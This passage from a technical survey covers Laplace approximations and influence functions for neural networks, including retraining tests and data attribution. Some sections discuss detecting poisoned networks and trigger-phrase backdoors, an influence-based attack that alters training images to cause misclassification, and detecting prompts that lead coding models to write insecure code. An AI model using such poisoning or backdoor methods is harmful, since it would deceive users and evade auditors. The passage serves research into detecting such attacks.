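2. Estimate the curvature. A negative eigenvalue would give the Gaussian a negative variance, so practitioners use the Gauss–Newton version of the Hessian, G = Σ JᵀΛJ. The sum runs over the training examples, J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and Λ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs.

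3. Add the prior precision α. This constant expresses the assumption that, before any data, each weight is near zero with variance 1/α. The covariance of the Gaussian is then (G + αI)⁻¹.

4. Simplify the matrix until it is possible to invert. A diagonal version ignores all correlations between weights. A Kronecker-factored version (KFAC), like EK-FAC, uses products of small matrices for each layer. A last-layer version puts a distribution over the final layer only.

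These simplifications accumulate. According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), Laplace on LoRA adapters needs Kronecker factors, and these still take so much memory that they need a truncated decomposition too. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) used a simpler approximation, a diagonal Gaussian over the classification head of BERT, a small language model, and found only a modest improvement in calibration.

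The prior precision α plays the same role as the damping constant δ in an influence function. In directions where G is zero, the variance is exactly 1/α, whatever the data. Practitioners usually choose the α that gives the best predictions on held-out data, so the Gaussian's width in its flattest directions depends on that tuning.

### Two ways to predict

The obvious way to use the Gaussian is to draw weights from it, run the real network at each draw, and average the predictions. The alternative is to replace the network with its linear expansion in the weights,

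f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*),

and average the predictions of that. The expansion is still a nonlinear function of the input x. Because it is linear in w, its outputs have a Gaussian distribution with covariance J(x)(G + αI)⁻¹J(x)ᵀ.

*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) compared the two on several image datasets. The results below are for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The log loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct class. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The detection score is the probability that a random image from a dataset of house numbers gets a more uncertain prediction than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is chance.

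| Prediction method | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 80.9% | 0.605 | 6.6 points | 0.792 |
| Laplace, real network at sampled weights | 21.7% | 2.114 | 9.5 points | 0.689 |
| The same, with a damped Gaussian | 80.8% | 0.588 | 5.2 points | 0.783 |
| Laplace, linearized network | 81.4% | 0.601 | 8.4 points | 0.843 |
| Linearized, computed over outputs | 81.0% | 0.555 | 1.7 points | 0.820 |

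The second and fourth rows use the same Gaussian, so their 60-percentage-point difference in accuracy comes entirely from linearizing the network. The last row is an equivalent calculation in terms of the network's outputs, which avoids the Kronecker simplification but uses only 3,200 training images. Immer and colleagues attribute its much better calibration to the full covariance.

The collapse in the second row barely shows in the calibration column, because a network that is right 22% of the time can still have a small calibration error if its confidence is also low. The pattern was different on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where sampled weights gave a calibration error of 41 points, against 1.7 for the single network, but a better detection score, 0.945 against 0.864. Neither score can replace the other, because a monitor that only flags unusual inputs depends on correct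 ranking, while a user who reads the stated probabilities depends on calibration.

### Why the real network fails at sampled weights

Researchers had known about this underfitting since at least 2001, and others found in 2019 that linearized predictions avoid it. Immer and colleagues gave an explanation. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact curvature of the loss for the linearized network, so using it fits a posterior to that network. Predicting with the original network then combines one model's posterior with another model's outputs.

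They illustrated the mismatch with a classifier that has two weights, a slope and a shift, and must learn a step from class 0 to class 1. As a reference, they drew 100,000 samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses gradients to propose distant moves and accepts or rejects them so that, in the long run, the samples follow the exact posterior. The true posterior was skewed and had mass only at positive slopes. The Laplace Gaussian was symmetric and also put mass on negative slopes, where the real classifier reverses the two classes. The linearized predictions closely resembled those from HMC.

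An even simpler model shows that the same thing can happen along a flat direction. Suppose the output is the product uv of two weights, and there is enough data to fix the product at 1. Training with a weight penalty gives u and v very close to 1. If u rises and v falls by the same amount, the output does not change to first order, so G is zero in that direction and the Gaussian has variance 1/α. Moving a distance s changes the real output to 1 − s²/2. With α = 0.1, the average of s² is 10, so networks sampled from the Gaussian have an average output of −4. The true posterior follows the curve uv = 1, which keeps the output near 1. The linearized output also stays at 1, exactly, along the straight line.

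Damping keeps the samples close to w*. With α = 10, the average output is 0.95. Damping restores the accuracy, as in the third row of the table, but also shrinks the disagreement between networks that was supposed to reveal unfamiliar inputs.

The failure also depends on which of many equivalent weight settings training reaches. The setting u = 10, v = 0.1 computes the same function as u = v = 1, and training without a weight penalty may stop there. The curve of good settings is much straighter there, and α = 0.1 gives an average output of 0.9 instead of −4. The linearized prediction is almost identical at the two settings. In *Walking on the Fiber*, Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025) attribute the fact that good settings form connected surfaces rather than isolated points to this kind of reparametrization and to the surplus of weights in large networks.

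Linearization keeps the flat directions but suppresses their effect on the training inputs, where J(x) is zero along them. On an unfamiliar input, J(x) may be nonzero along these directions, and the variance of the prediction then rises in proportion to 1/α. The method can therefore flag unusual inputs, but the strength of the signal depends heavily on α, which is tuned.

### Comparisons with sampling on real data

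Reichlin and colleagues compared several Laplace methods with HMC and SGLD on six small classification datasets, using a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 units. They also included Riemannian Laplace, which bends the sampled steps to follow the loss surface. The table gives the test log loss, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Laplace, sampled weights | Laplace, linearized | Riemannian Laplace | HMC | SGLD |
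|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 0.64 |
| Breast | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.52 | 0.65 |
| Glass | 2.28 | 3.59 | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.36 |
| Ionosphere | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Vehicle | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Waveform | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Australian, Breast and Ionosphere have two classes, so a model that always gives each class a probability of 50% has a log loss of 0.69. Laplace with sampled weights did slightly worse than that on all three. Linearizing improved the score on five of the six datasets. Making the samples follow the curved surface improved it on all six, as one would expect if the trouble comes from straight lines leaving that surface. Combining the two remedies worked badly, and the linearized Riemannian version had a log loss of 13.5 on Ionosphere and 15.9 on Glass.

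HMC is supposed to be the reference here, but it often scored worst. The exact posterior may predict badly for this network and prior, or the chains may not have reached it. The SGLD results suggest that poor convergence was at least part of the problem, because both samplers are meant to draw from the same posterior, yet their losses differ by a factor of two or more on Australian, Breast and Ionosphere. Unless the runs used different priors or temperatures, at least one sampler did not sample the posterior accurately, and the table cannot show how far any Laplace method is from the true posterior.

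Two methods can also agree on one score by accident. On Waveform, linearized Laplace and HMC had almost the same log loss, but their calibration errors were 23 and 6.5 points, so their predictions must have differed. Comparing the predicted probabilities on each input would be more informative than either score.

The Laplace results also vary between studies. Immer and colleagues found linearized losses of 0.32 on Australian, 0.29 on Ionosphere and 0.86 on Glass, far better than the values in the table for datasets with the same names. They used a network with two layers of 50 tanh units and tuned the prior precision for each dataset. Reichlin and colleagues acknowledge that their Laplace scores are worse than in other studies, and say that the method is sensitive to network size and the quality of w*. They were also testing their own new sampling method, so they had less reason to tune the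 methods they compared it with.

Their image results also show that a method can have a lower calibration error despite a worse log loss. For a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with a posterior over the last two layers, Laplace with sampled weights had a log loss of 2.29, close to the 2.30 from uniform guessing among the ten classes. Its calibration error was 4.6 points, compared with 8.9 points for an ensemble of separately trained networks, whose log loss was 1.55.

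Comparisons of this kind would be easier to interpret if they reported the sampler's error. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) does this for LoRA adapters. It repeats the sampling four times independently at a range of temperatures, and reports the spread between repetitions separately from the error due to its modelling assumptions. It shows both alongside the Laplace prediction, so a reader can see whether the gap between the prediction and the sampling results is larger than the noise.

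### When the Gaussian converges to the posterior

Schillings, Sprungk and Wacker (2019), in *On the Convergence of the Laplace Approximation*, worked out when the approximation becomes exact as data accumulate. They measured the error by the Hellinger distance, which is at least as large as the difference in any event's probability under two distributions. The distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n if the Hessian at the minimum stays invertible and some smoothness and tail conditions hold.

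When the Hessian is singular, the Laplace approximation can converge to the true posterior only if two conditions hold. First, the set of weights that minimize the loss must be straight, because with more data the true posterior concentrates around that set while the Laplace Gaussian concentrates around the flat subspace of the Hessian, and the two must coincide. Second, the prior must be Gaussian along the flat directions, because the data don't constrain the weights there and the posterior is just the prior. Conversely, the approximation converges at the usual rate if the prior is Gaussian, the loss is exactly constant along a fixed set of straight directions, and the remaining directions meet the ordinary conditions.

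Numerical tests covered both cases, using two weights and a Gaussian prior. When the loss depended only on the difference x₂ − x₁, the distance between the Gaussian approximation and the posterior rose briefly, then fell as the number of data points n grew. When the loss was (x₂ − x₁²)², the minimizers formed a parabola, but the Gaussian spread along its tangent line. The distance did not go to zero in this case because more data narrowed the posterior around the parabola without reducing its curvature.

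Most neural networks resemble the parabola because their flat directions are curved. The scaling symmetry of a ReLU unit produces curves of the form uv = constant, and the product BA in a LoRA adapter has the same symmetry. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a larger training set to fix the real network's Laplace posterior. The linearized network's outputs are linear in the weights, so its flat directions are straight. With a Gaussian prior, it meets the theorem's conditions as long as the loss has a unique, properly curved minimum in the other directions. The Gaussian is then a sound approximation for the linearized network, which supports using that network for prediction.

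Even when the Hessian is invertible, the posterior can be slow to approach a Gaussian. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, plotted the posterior of a two-weight network, a·tanh(bx), for different true values of a and b. With 5,000 data points it was still far from Gaussian, even when both true values were nonzero and so the truth was not at a singular point.

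### Good calibration from a wrong posterior

The practical defence of Laplace methods is that users need useful predictions, not an accurate distribution over weights. Wei and Lau provide theoretical support for separating the two. They show that in singular models, different constants govern the quality of a posterior approximation and the error of its predictions, so an approximation that is closer to the posterior can predict worse. For the same reason, a good predictive score is no evidence that the approximation is close to the posterior.

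Experimental results are mixed but often favourable. In the experiments of Immer and colleagues, the linearized version usually matched or beat the single network, though on a dataset of handwritten digits its log loss was worse, at 0.250 against the single network's 0.094. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) confines the Gaussian to a small subspace of the weights. This gave better log loss and calibration than the other methods tested on its classification datasets, and also did better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

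Miani, Warburg and colleagues (2022), in *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations*, changed the training as well. An autoencoder compresses an input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. When they fitted a Laplace approximation to an autoencoder after training, its uncertainty grew with distance from the training data, so it could detect unusual inputs, but it was badly calibrated on ordinary ones. They then updated the Gaussian approximation throughout training and optimized the weights under that uncertainty, and they report good calibration in both the compressed numbers and the reconstructions. They argue that the approximation has to be centred where the Hessian gives useful uncertainty, and that nothing in ordinary training steers the weights to such a point.

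For a safety monitor, this defence holds only for the kinds of input that have been tested. Tuning α on held-out data from the training distribution checks the uncertainty only on familiar inputs. The uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs depends on directions in parameter space that those data do not constrain, so the monitor also needs to be tested on the kinds of unusual input it is supposed to catch.

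### The size of the region around a network

The Laplace approximation also gives an estimate of how much weight space behaves like the trained network. Take the region in which the divergence from the network's predictions stays below a small cutoff a. If the divergence is ½vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher matrix, this region is an ellipsoid with volume

[π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1)] · (2a)^(d/2) / √(det F).

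A single zero eigenvalue makes the Laplace estimate of the region's volume infinite, and many tiny ones make it depend on the damping. The volume matters because a larger region takes less information to specify the network's behaviour, so a hidden or badly generalizing behaviour might show up as an unusually small region.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured such regions by sampling. They pick a random direction from the trained weights, find the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff, and average r^d over many directions. Because some regions have infinite volume, they weight the volume by the distribution used to initialize the network, which turns it into a probability. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, and a cutoff of 0.01 nats, they estimate the chance that a random initialization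 lands in the region at about one in 10^360,000,000.

The simple version of this estimator is correct on average, but in practice its estimates are almost always wrong, typically by millions of orders of magnitude. Suppose half the axes of an ellipsoid have length 1 and the other half have length 100. The volume depends on the geometric mean of the lengths, which is 10. In a random direction, the boundary is only about 1.4 from the center, because the short axes limit the distance. The estimate is therefore too small by a factor of seven per weight, or 2.9 million orders of magnitude for 3.4 million weights. The correct average depends on rare directions that point almost entirely along the long axes, and no feasible number of samples will include them.

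Large errors are at least likely to be underestimates. The probability of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so a larger estimate is almost certainly a better one. Scherlis and Belrose used this to compare ways of favouring flatter directions when sampling. For a true ellipsoid, choosing directions with the full Fisher matrix would give the exact volume from a single sample. In a network with 4,810 weights, this method barely improved on random directions, even with a damping constant tuned to give the largest estimate. Using only the diagonal of the matrix, or the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps, worked much better.

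They were surprised by this and suggest that the flattest directions at w* may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the region. That would fit the curved surfaces described above, but it does not explain why the diagonal does so well. They say it is still unclear how close even their best estimates are to the truth, and propose a slower SGLD-based calculation as a possible reference.

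One of their results seems to support the quadratic picture. As they changed the cutoff a, the volume for Pythia 31M grew roughly like a^(d/2), as it would for an ellipsoid, whereas LLC estimates of the exponent are usually far below d/2. They think the difference comes from using the divergence in place of the training loss, or from the Gaussian weighting. The sampling method could also explain it. Nearly every random direction has some component along a steep axis, so at small cutoffs the distance r to the region's edge grows like √a, and r^d grows like a^(d/2), even if the region has a different shape in directions that the sample misses. For the loss u² + v⁴, the true volume grows like a^(3/4), but r^d grows like a¹ along any fixed direction other than the v-axis.

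The result closest to a safety use concerns poisoned networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and poisoned a second version by adding a loss term that rewarded failure on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data well. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller estimated region, with or without the improved choice of directions. The difference appeared on held-out images and on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike, so the test did not need the poisoned examples.

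The order was the opposite for much of training. It reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's performance on the validation and poison sets diverged sharply from the clean network's. A single measurement would therefore be hard to interpret without a clean twin for comparison. Both estimates are also lower bounds of unknown tightness, and each is close to the largest single sample. One outlier nearly closed the gap between the simple and improved estimates for the clean network. The poison in this experiment made the classifier generalize badly, and a backdoor that changes behaviour only on a rare trigger might alter the region much less.

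## Influence functions against retraining

The size of the region around a network might show that someone poisoned its training data, but not which examples were poisoned. Influence functions can point an auditor to particular examples, and the obvious way to check them is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one example and training again. Influence estimates match the retraining results for simple models but often don't for neural networks. Later studies examined whether flaws in the estimates or in the test explained the mismatch.

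### The early comparisons

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a logistic regression classifier with 7,840 weights on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the classifier got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the test loss matched closely. They also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 weights that had not converged and whose Hessian needed damping. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

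In one of Koh and Liang's tests, influence functions failed on a linear model, a support vector machine. It uses the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line as the model's score for the right answer rises, then bends and stays at zero. ReLU units have the same kind of bend. The second derivative of the hinge loss is zero on both sides of the bend, so the Hessian contains no information about how close an example is to it, and the influence estimates were much too large. When Koh and Liang kept the same trained weights but recalculated the estimates with a slightly rounded bend, the correlation with retraining was 0.95.

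Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, concluded that influence estimates are less reliable for larger networks. They first used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. For a small network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the retraining results. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Approximating the inverse Hessian instead of computing it exactly made the estimates only slightly worse, so this approximation was not the main source of error.

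Their results on images were less consistent. On MNIST, the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a small convolutional network and 0.22 for a 50-layer one. Weight decay usually raised the correlation on MNIST, but for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. The retraining was also noisy. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more epochs without deleting anything, the loss on one of their two test images changed by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of a single photograph.

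Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the validation procedure might be causing the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They objected to rank correlation because it was about 0.85 both in one case where the predicted sizes followed the real ones and in another where they did not. They also objected to retraining from the already trained weights. On MNIST this made the test loss jump around, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum.

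This reply does not settle the matter. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer on Iris and computed influence for that layer alone, so their result may not hold for whole networks. Their own tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also gave poor scores for larger networks. A rank correlation is enough for an auditor who only wants a shortlist of suspicious documents, but not for one who wants to know how much a document mattered.

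### Separating the causes of disagreement

Bae and colleagues measured the causes separately. They started from ordinary retraining without one example and turned it into an influence estimate in five steps. At each step they recorded how much the network's outputs on the training data changed.

1. Warm-start gap: start the retraining from the trained weights w* instead of the original random initialization.

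2. Proximity gap: add the penalty ½δ|w − w*|² that damping implies.

3. Non-convergence gap: replace the training loss with one that w* already minimizes, so that the result no longer includes the benefit of extra training.

4. Linearization error: replace the network with its linear expansion in the weights, and the loss with a quadratic.

5. Solver error: approximate the product with the inverse matrix instead of computing it exactly.

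| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Network with two hidden layers, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| 20-layer convolutional network, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

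The rows use different output scales, so values can be compared only within a row. Linearization error contributed almost nothing to the disagreement in the image networks. The transformer is the only language model in the study, and its linearization error was about a sixth of its smallest gap, so the result is less reassuring for language models than for image classifiers.

These results explain some of what Basu and colleagues saw. Stronger weight decay reduced every source of disagreement. More width reduced the linearization error, and depth had no strong effect. Raising the damping δ reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Heavy damping therefore makes the calculation more accurate but moves it further from the results of retraining.

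### What influence functions estimate

After the first three changes, the retraining problem has become what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of example k it is the weight setting that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ Bᵢ(w) − (1/n) ℓₖ(w) + ½δ|w − w*|².

Here Bᵢ is the Bregman divergence between the new and old outputs on example i. If f is the new output and f* the output at w*,

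Bᵢ = ℓᵢ(f) − ℓᵢ(f*) − Dℓᵢ(f*)·(f − f*),

where Dℓᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. Bᵢ is the height of the loss above its own tangent at the old output. For half the squared error it equals ½|f − f*|², and for the usual classification loss it is the divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities. In both cases the correct label cancels out. The first term therefore holds the network to its current predictions, whether they are right or wrong. The second term pushes the network to fit example k worse, and the third keeps the weights near w*.

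At w*, every Bᵢ is zero and has zero slope, even if training stopped early, and the curvature of their average is exactly the Gauss–Newton matrix G. If the factor 1/n in front of ℓₖ becomes a variable h, the solution moves away from w* at the rate (G + δI)⁻¹Dℓₖ(w*), which is the damped influence formula. The formula is therefore the exact first derivative of the PBRF, whether or not training converged.

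A model with one weight illustrates why early stopping matters. Suppose the model predicts the same number w for all of 100 examples, the loss is half the squared error, and the examples average 10. Training stops early, at w* = 9. Deleting an example with the value 20 lowers the average to 9.90, so the true effect of the deletion is −0.10. But resuming training without that example moves the weight from 9 to 9.90, a change of +0.90, because the model also finishes learning the other 99 examples. The undamped influence estimate and the PBRF both give −0.11. Anyone who used resumed training as the reference would conclude that the estimate had the wrong sign.

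Influence estimates can also change sign during training. In the same model, the estimated effect of deleting an example with the value 9.5 is −0.005 at w = 9, because the example pulls the weight up, and +0.005 at w = 10, because it pulls the weight down. An auditor who scores an early checkpoint could therefore mistake a harmful example for a helpful one.

For a multilayer perceptron, the influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.974 and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.916 with the PBRF, but only 0.032 and 0.039 with actual retraining. Agreement with the PBRF was weaker in some convolutional networks. For LeNet, an early design, the Pearson correlation was 0.93 but the rank correlation was only 0.52, so the ranking was unreliable even against the PBRF, the more favourable reference.

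Basu and colleagues found better agreement with retraining than Bae and colleagues did in some of the same architectures. One likely reason is that Basu and colleagues deleted the examples with the highest influence scores, while Bae and colleagues deleted 20 at random. Most randomly chosen examples have effects too small to distinguish from the changes that retraining causes anyway. In a small convolutional network, Basu and colleagues also found much lower correlations for training images with low scores than for those with the highest scores.

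To remove the effect of extra training from the check, Bae and colleagues continued training two copies of a network, one on all the data and one without the chosen example, and compared the copies with each other. On four datasets, the Pearson correlations with the influence estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.92. When they instead compared the copy trained without the example with the original network, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

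### What this means for an auditor

An auditor who wants to assign blame or filter data for the next training run needs to know whether the model would have learned a harmful behaviour without a particular document in its training data. The influence score instead accurately estimates how the finished model would change if a small adjustment made it fit the document worse while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. This quantity is called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Bae and colleagues argue that finding influential or mislabelled examples doesn't require exact agreement with retraining. In a test on MNIST with 10% of the labels randomized, influence functions and the PBRF both helped to find the bad labels.

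Influence estimates can differ greatly from the results of retraining when a network has memorized a poisoned example. Suppose one of 10,000 training examples contains a trigger phrase, and the response to that phrase depends on a single weight that no other example affects. The weight starts at 0, which gives the harmful answer a probability of 50%. Training on the poisoned example raises the weight to 7 and the probability to 99.9%. Without this example, the weight would have stayed at 0.

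At w = 7 the network fits the poisoned example, so the slope of the loss on that example is only −0.0009. With δ = 0.001, the influence estimate is that deleting the example would shift the weight by −0.0009/(10,000 × 0.001), or −0.00009. The PBRF gives the same value. Resuming training without the example would not move the weight, because nothing pulls it back towards 0, so removing the behaviour requires training from scratch.

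The ranking is still correct in this case, because every other example has zero influence on the trigger. An auditor using the score would find the right document but underestimate its effect by a factor of almost 80,000. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a document was harmless, especially if the network fits it almost perfectly.

### When training is random

Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead use influence functions to predict the whole distribution of models that training could produce. To estimate the effect of removing an example, they train several networks on the full data, compute the example's influence on each network's weights, and shift the weights by that amount. The shifted networks are approximate samples from the distribution that retraining without the example would give.

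Part of their justification comes from differentiating through the training run, as in their convergence result for the pseudo-inverse. Let r be the sensitivity of the weights to a reduction in example k's weight. Each training step with step size η and minibatch Hessian Hₜ updates it to

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + η × (the example's share of the minibatch gradient).

The first term carries earlier contributions forward, shrinking them in directions of positive curvature and leaving them unchanged where it is zero. The second term adds the example's direct contribution when it appears in the batch. In long runs on the concrete-strength data, the changes predicted this way reached a correlation of about 90% with those predicted by influence functions.

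The convergence proof requires the example's gradient to have no component along the flat directions of the minimum. Otherwise, the contributions in those directions accumulate and the sensitivity diverges. A second proof covers a posterior with very large inverse temperature t. It shows that, for small changes in an example's weight, shifting the sampled networks by their influence gives the closest match to the new posterior among a broad class of smooth shifts. Neither result covers the memorized trigger, because removing the poison completely frees a network parameter that even a tiny remaining share of the poison would constrain.

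On this view, a training example can also affect the spread of outcomes more than the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that in a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the networks disagree far more. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal would reduce the variation between runs, and retraining confirmed the prediction. Evaluations that track only the average, including the widely used linear datamodeling score, miss such effects. These effects could matter for safety because a document might make an occasional run turn out badly while leaving the average almost unchanged.

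Randomness also limits what retraining can verify. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Detecting a shift of 0.1 points at two standard errors would take about 7,200 runs with a given training example and 7,200 without it. Detecting a shift of five points would take about three runs with and three without. Retraining is therefore practical for testing the effect of large groups of examples, but rarely that of a single one.

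### A controlled test on language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on groups of training sentences. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every training sentence they could find that contained it. They trained one GPT-2-type model on the full data and another on the filtered data. If only the model trained on the full data learned the property, they took the removed sentences to be its source and checked whether influence functions ranked them near the top. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

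The comparison covered three approximations. GradSim ignores curvature and compares gradients directly. TrackStar replaces the Hessian with correlations among the gradients. K-FAC, which Laplace methods also use, is a simpler version of EK-FAC. All three used compressed gradients scaled to the same length, so their scores could rank sentences but not predict the size of a change.

The grammatical tests used pairs of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction being tested. The highest shares were 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", up to 51% for question structure and for words such as "anymore"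 that depend on a negative, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself".

Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". K-FAC did best and GradSim did worst on all four constructions. This is better evidence for correcting for curvature than the bad-advice experiment, where EK-FAC barely improved on gradient similarity.

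Facts were harder to trace. For the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, a sentence counted as a hit only if it mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences were hits for a model trained on a general corpus, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names. Scaling the gradients to equal length seems to have favoured very short fragments, such as a place name and a date.

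BM25, a standard keyword search, found the reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on question structure. It did worse on the rest, but the scoring put it at a disadvantage on facts, because subtracting the score for the wrong answer cancels the words both versions share. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone. An auditor who already knows which words to look for should therefore try a keyword search first.

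The retraining results for facts also need care, because the net change in accuracy understates how many answers changed. The Wikipedia model correctly answered about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported. After retraining without the supporting sentences, it got 261 of these wrong and still got about 400 right. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 100 facts, so the retrained model must have correctly answered about 160 that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to reduced interference between answers, such as "Warsaw" no longer competing with "Prague" for the Czech Republic. They trained with only one random seed, so chance could explain some of the gains and losses.

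### Finding bad data and suspicious prompts

Finding bad data is easier than predicting the outcome of retraining, since the scores only have to rank the bad examples near the top. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews this use alongside tracing predictions. In an early test, Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails labeled as spam or not spam. They ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss, which approximates how badly the model would do on that email without having trained on it. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random.

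They also traced a fault they had planted in a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. They removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made errors on many other children. For one such error, those four patients were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The size of the coefficient on the "child" feature did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients.

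Attackers can use the same derivatives. Koh and Liang used them to alter training images invisibly so that an image classifier, retrained only in its top layer, would misclassify a chosen test image. Altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to cause the error for 57% of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly, and altering ten was enough for all but one. The attack retrained the model after every adjustment, so its success did not depend on a single linear prediction being accurate.

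More recently, Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) applied influence functions to prompts that arrive after training. In *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, they look for batches containing prompts that lead a coding model to write insecure software. For each prompt, their method, CodeSIFT, estimates how far the weights would move if the model's response became a training example. It then tests whether these estimates differ between the batch and a set of harmless prompts. Because the pretraining data of these models are usually secret, they estimate the curvature from a public collection of code.

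The tests used models with three to seven billion weights and two sets of 200 malicious prompts. When a moderate or large share of a batch was malicious, the method reached an AUROC of up to 0.98, where AUROC is the probability that a contaminated batch scores higher than a clean one. Three tools that scan the code for known vulnerabilities did much worse, and some of them scored below chance on some models.

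The method's curvature estimate is crude because it keeps only one of the two small matrices K-FAC uses for each layer. This matters less for detection than for predicting the effects of retraining. The inverse curvature gives the most weight to directions that ordinary code barely constrains, and an unusual response is likely to have a gradient in those directions. The damping affects the size of every score, but it applies equally to the suspicious batch and the harmless reference set, so the comparison does not depend on the absolute size being right.

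## Hessian-based and sampled influence on the same retraining tests

The retraining tests in the previous section checked influence estimates built from gradients and curvature. Kreer and colleagues ran the same retraining tests on EK-FAC and on their Bayesian influence function (BIF), which doesn't need a Hessian. The two methods scored about equally on a small image classifier, but the BIF did worse on a small language model.

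### From sampled weights to an influence score

The local BIF measures whether the loss on a training example and the loss on a query rise and fall together as the weights vary near w*. A query can be a test image or an answer whose origin an auditor wants to trace. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Start a chain at the trained weights w*.

2. Run the network on every training example of interest and on every query, and record each loss.

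3. Take one SGLD step, including the pull towards w*.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of draws, then do the same with further chains.

5. For each pair of training example and query, compute the covariance of the two recorded losses over all the draws, and reverse its sign.

Suppose three draws give losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on a training example and 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 on a query. The losses deviate from their averages by −0.2, 0 and 0.2 on the example and by −0.3, 0 and 0.3 on the query. The products of the paired deviations add up to 0.12, and dividing by the number of draws minus one gives a covariance of 0.06. The BIF is the negative of the covariance, −0.06, so giving the example more weight in training should lower the loss on the query.

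In a language model, the same run can record the loss on every token (a word or part of a word), so it also yields the influence of each training token on each query token. Kreer and colleagues tried this on Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion weights. The most strongly related tokens included translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numbers with their spellings, such as "3" and "three". They used correlations here instead of covariances because the tokens with the most variable losses would dominate the covariances.

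### What the terms beyond the first add

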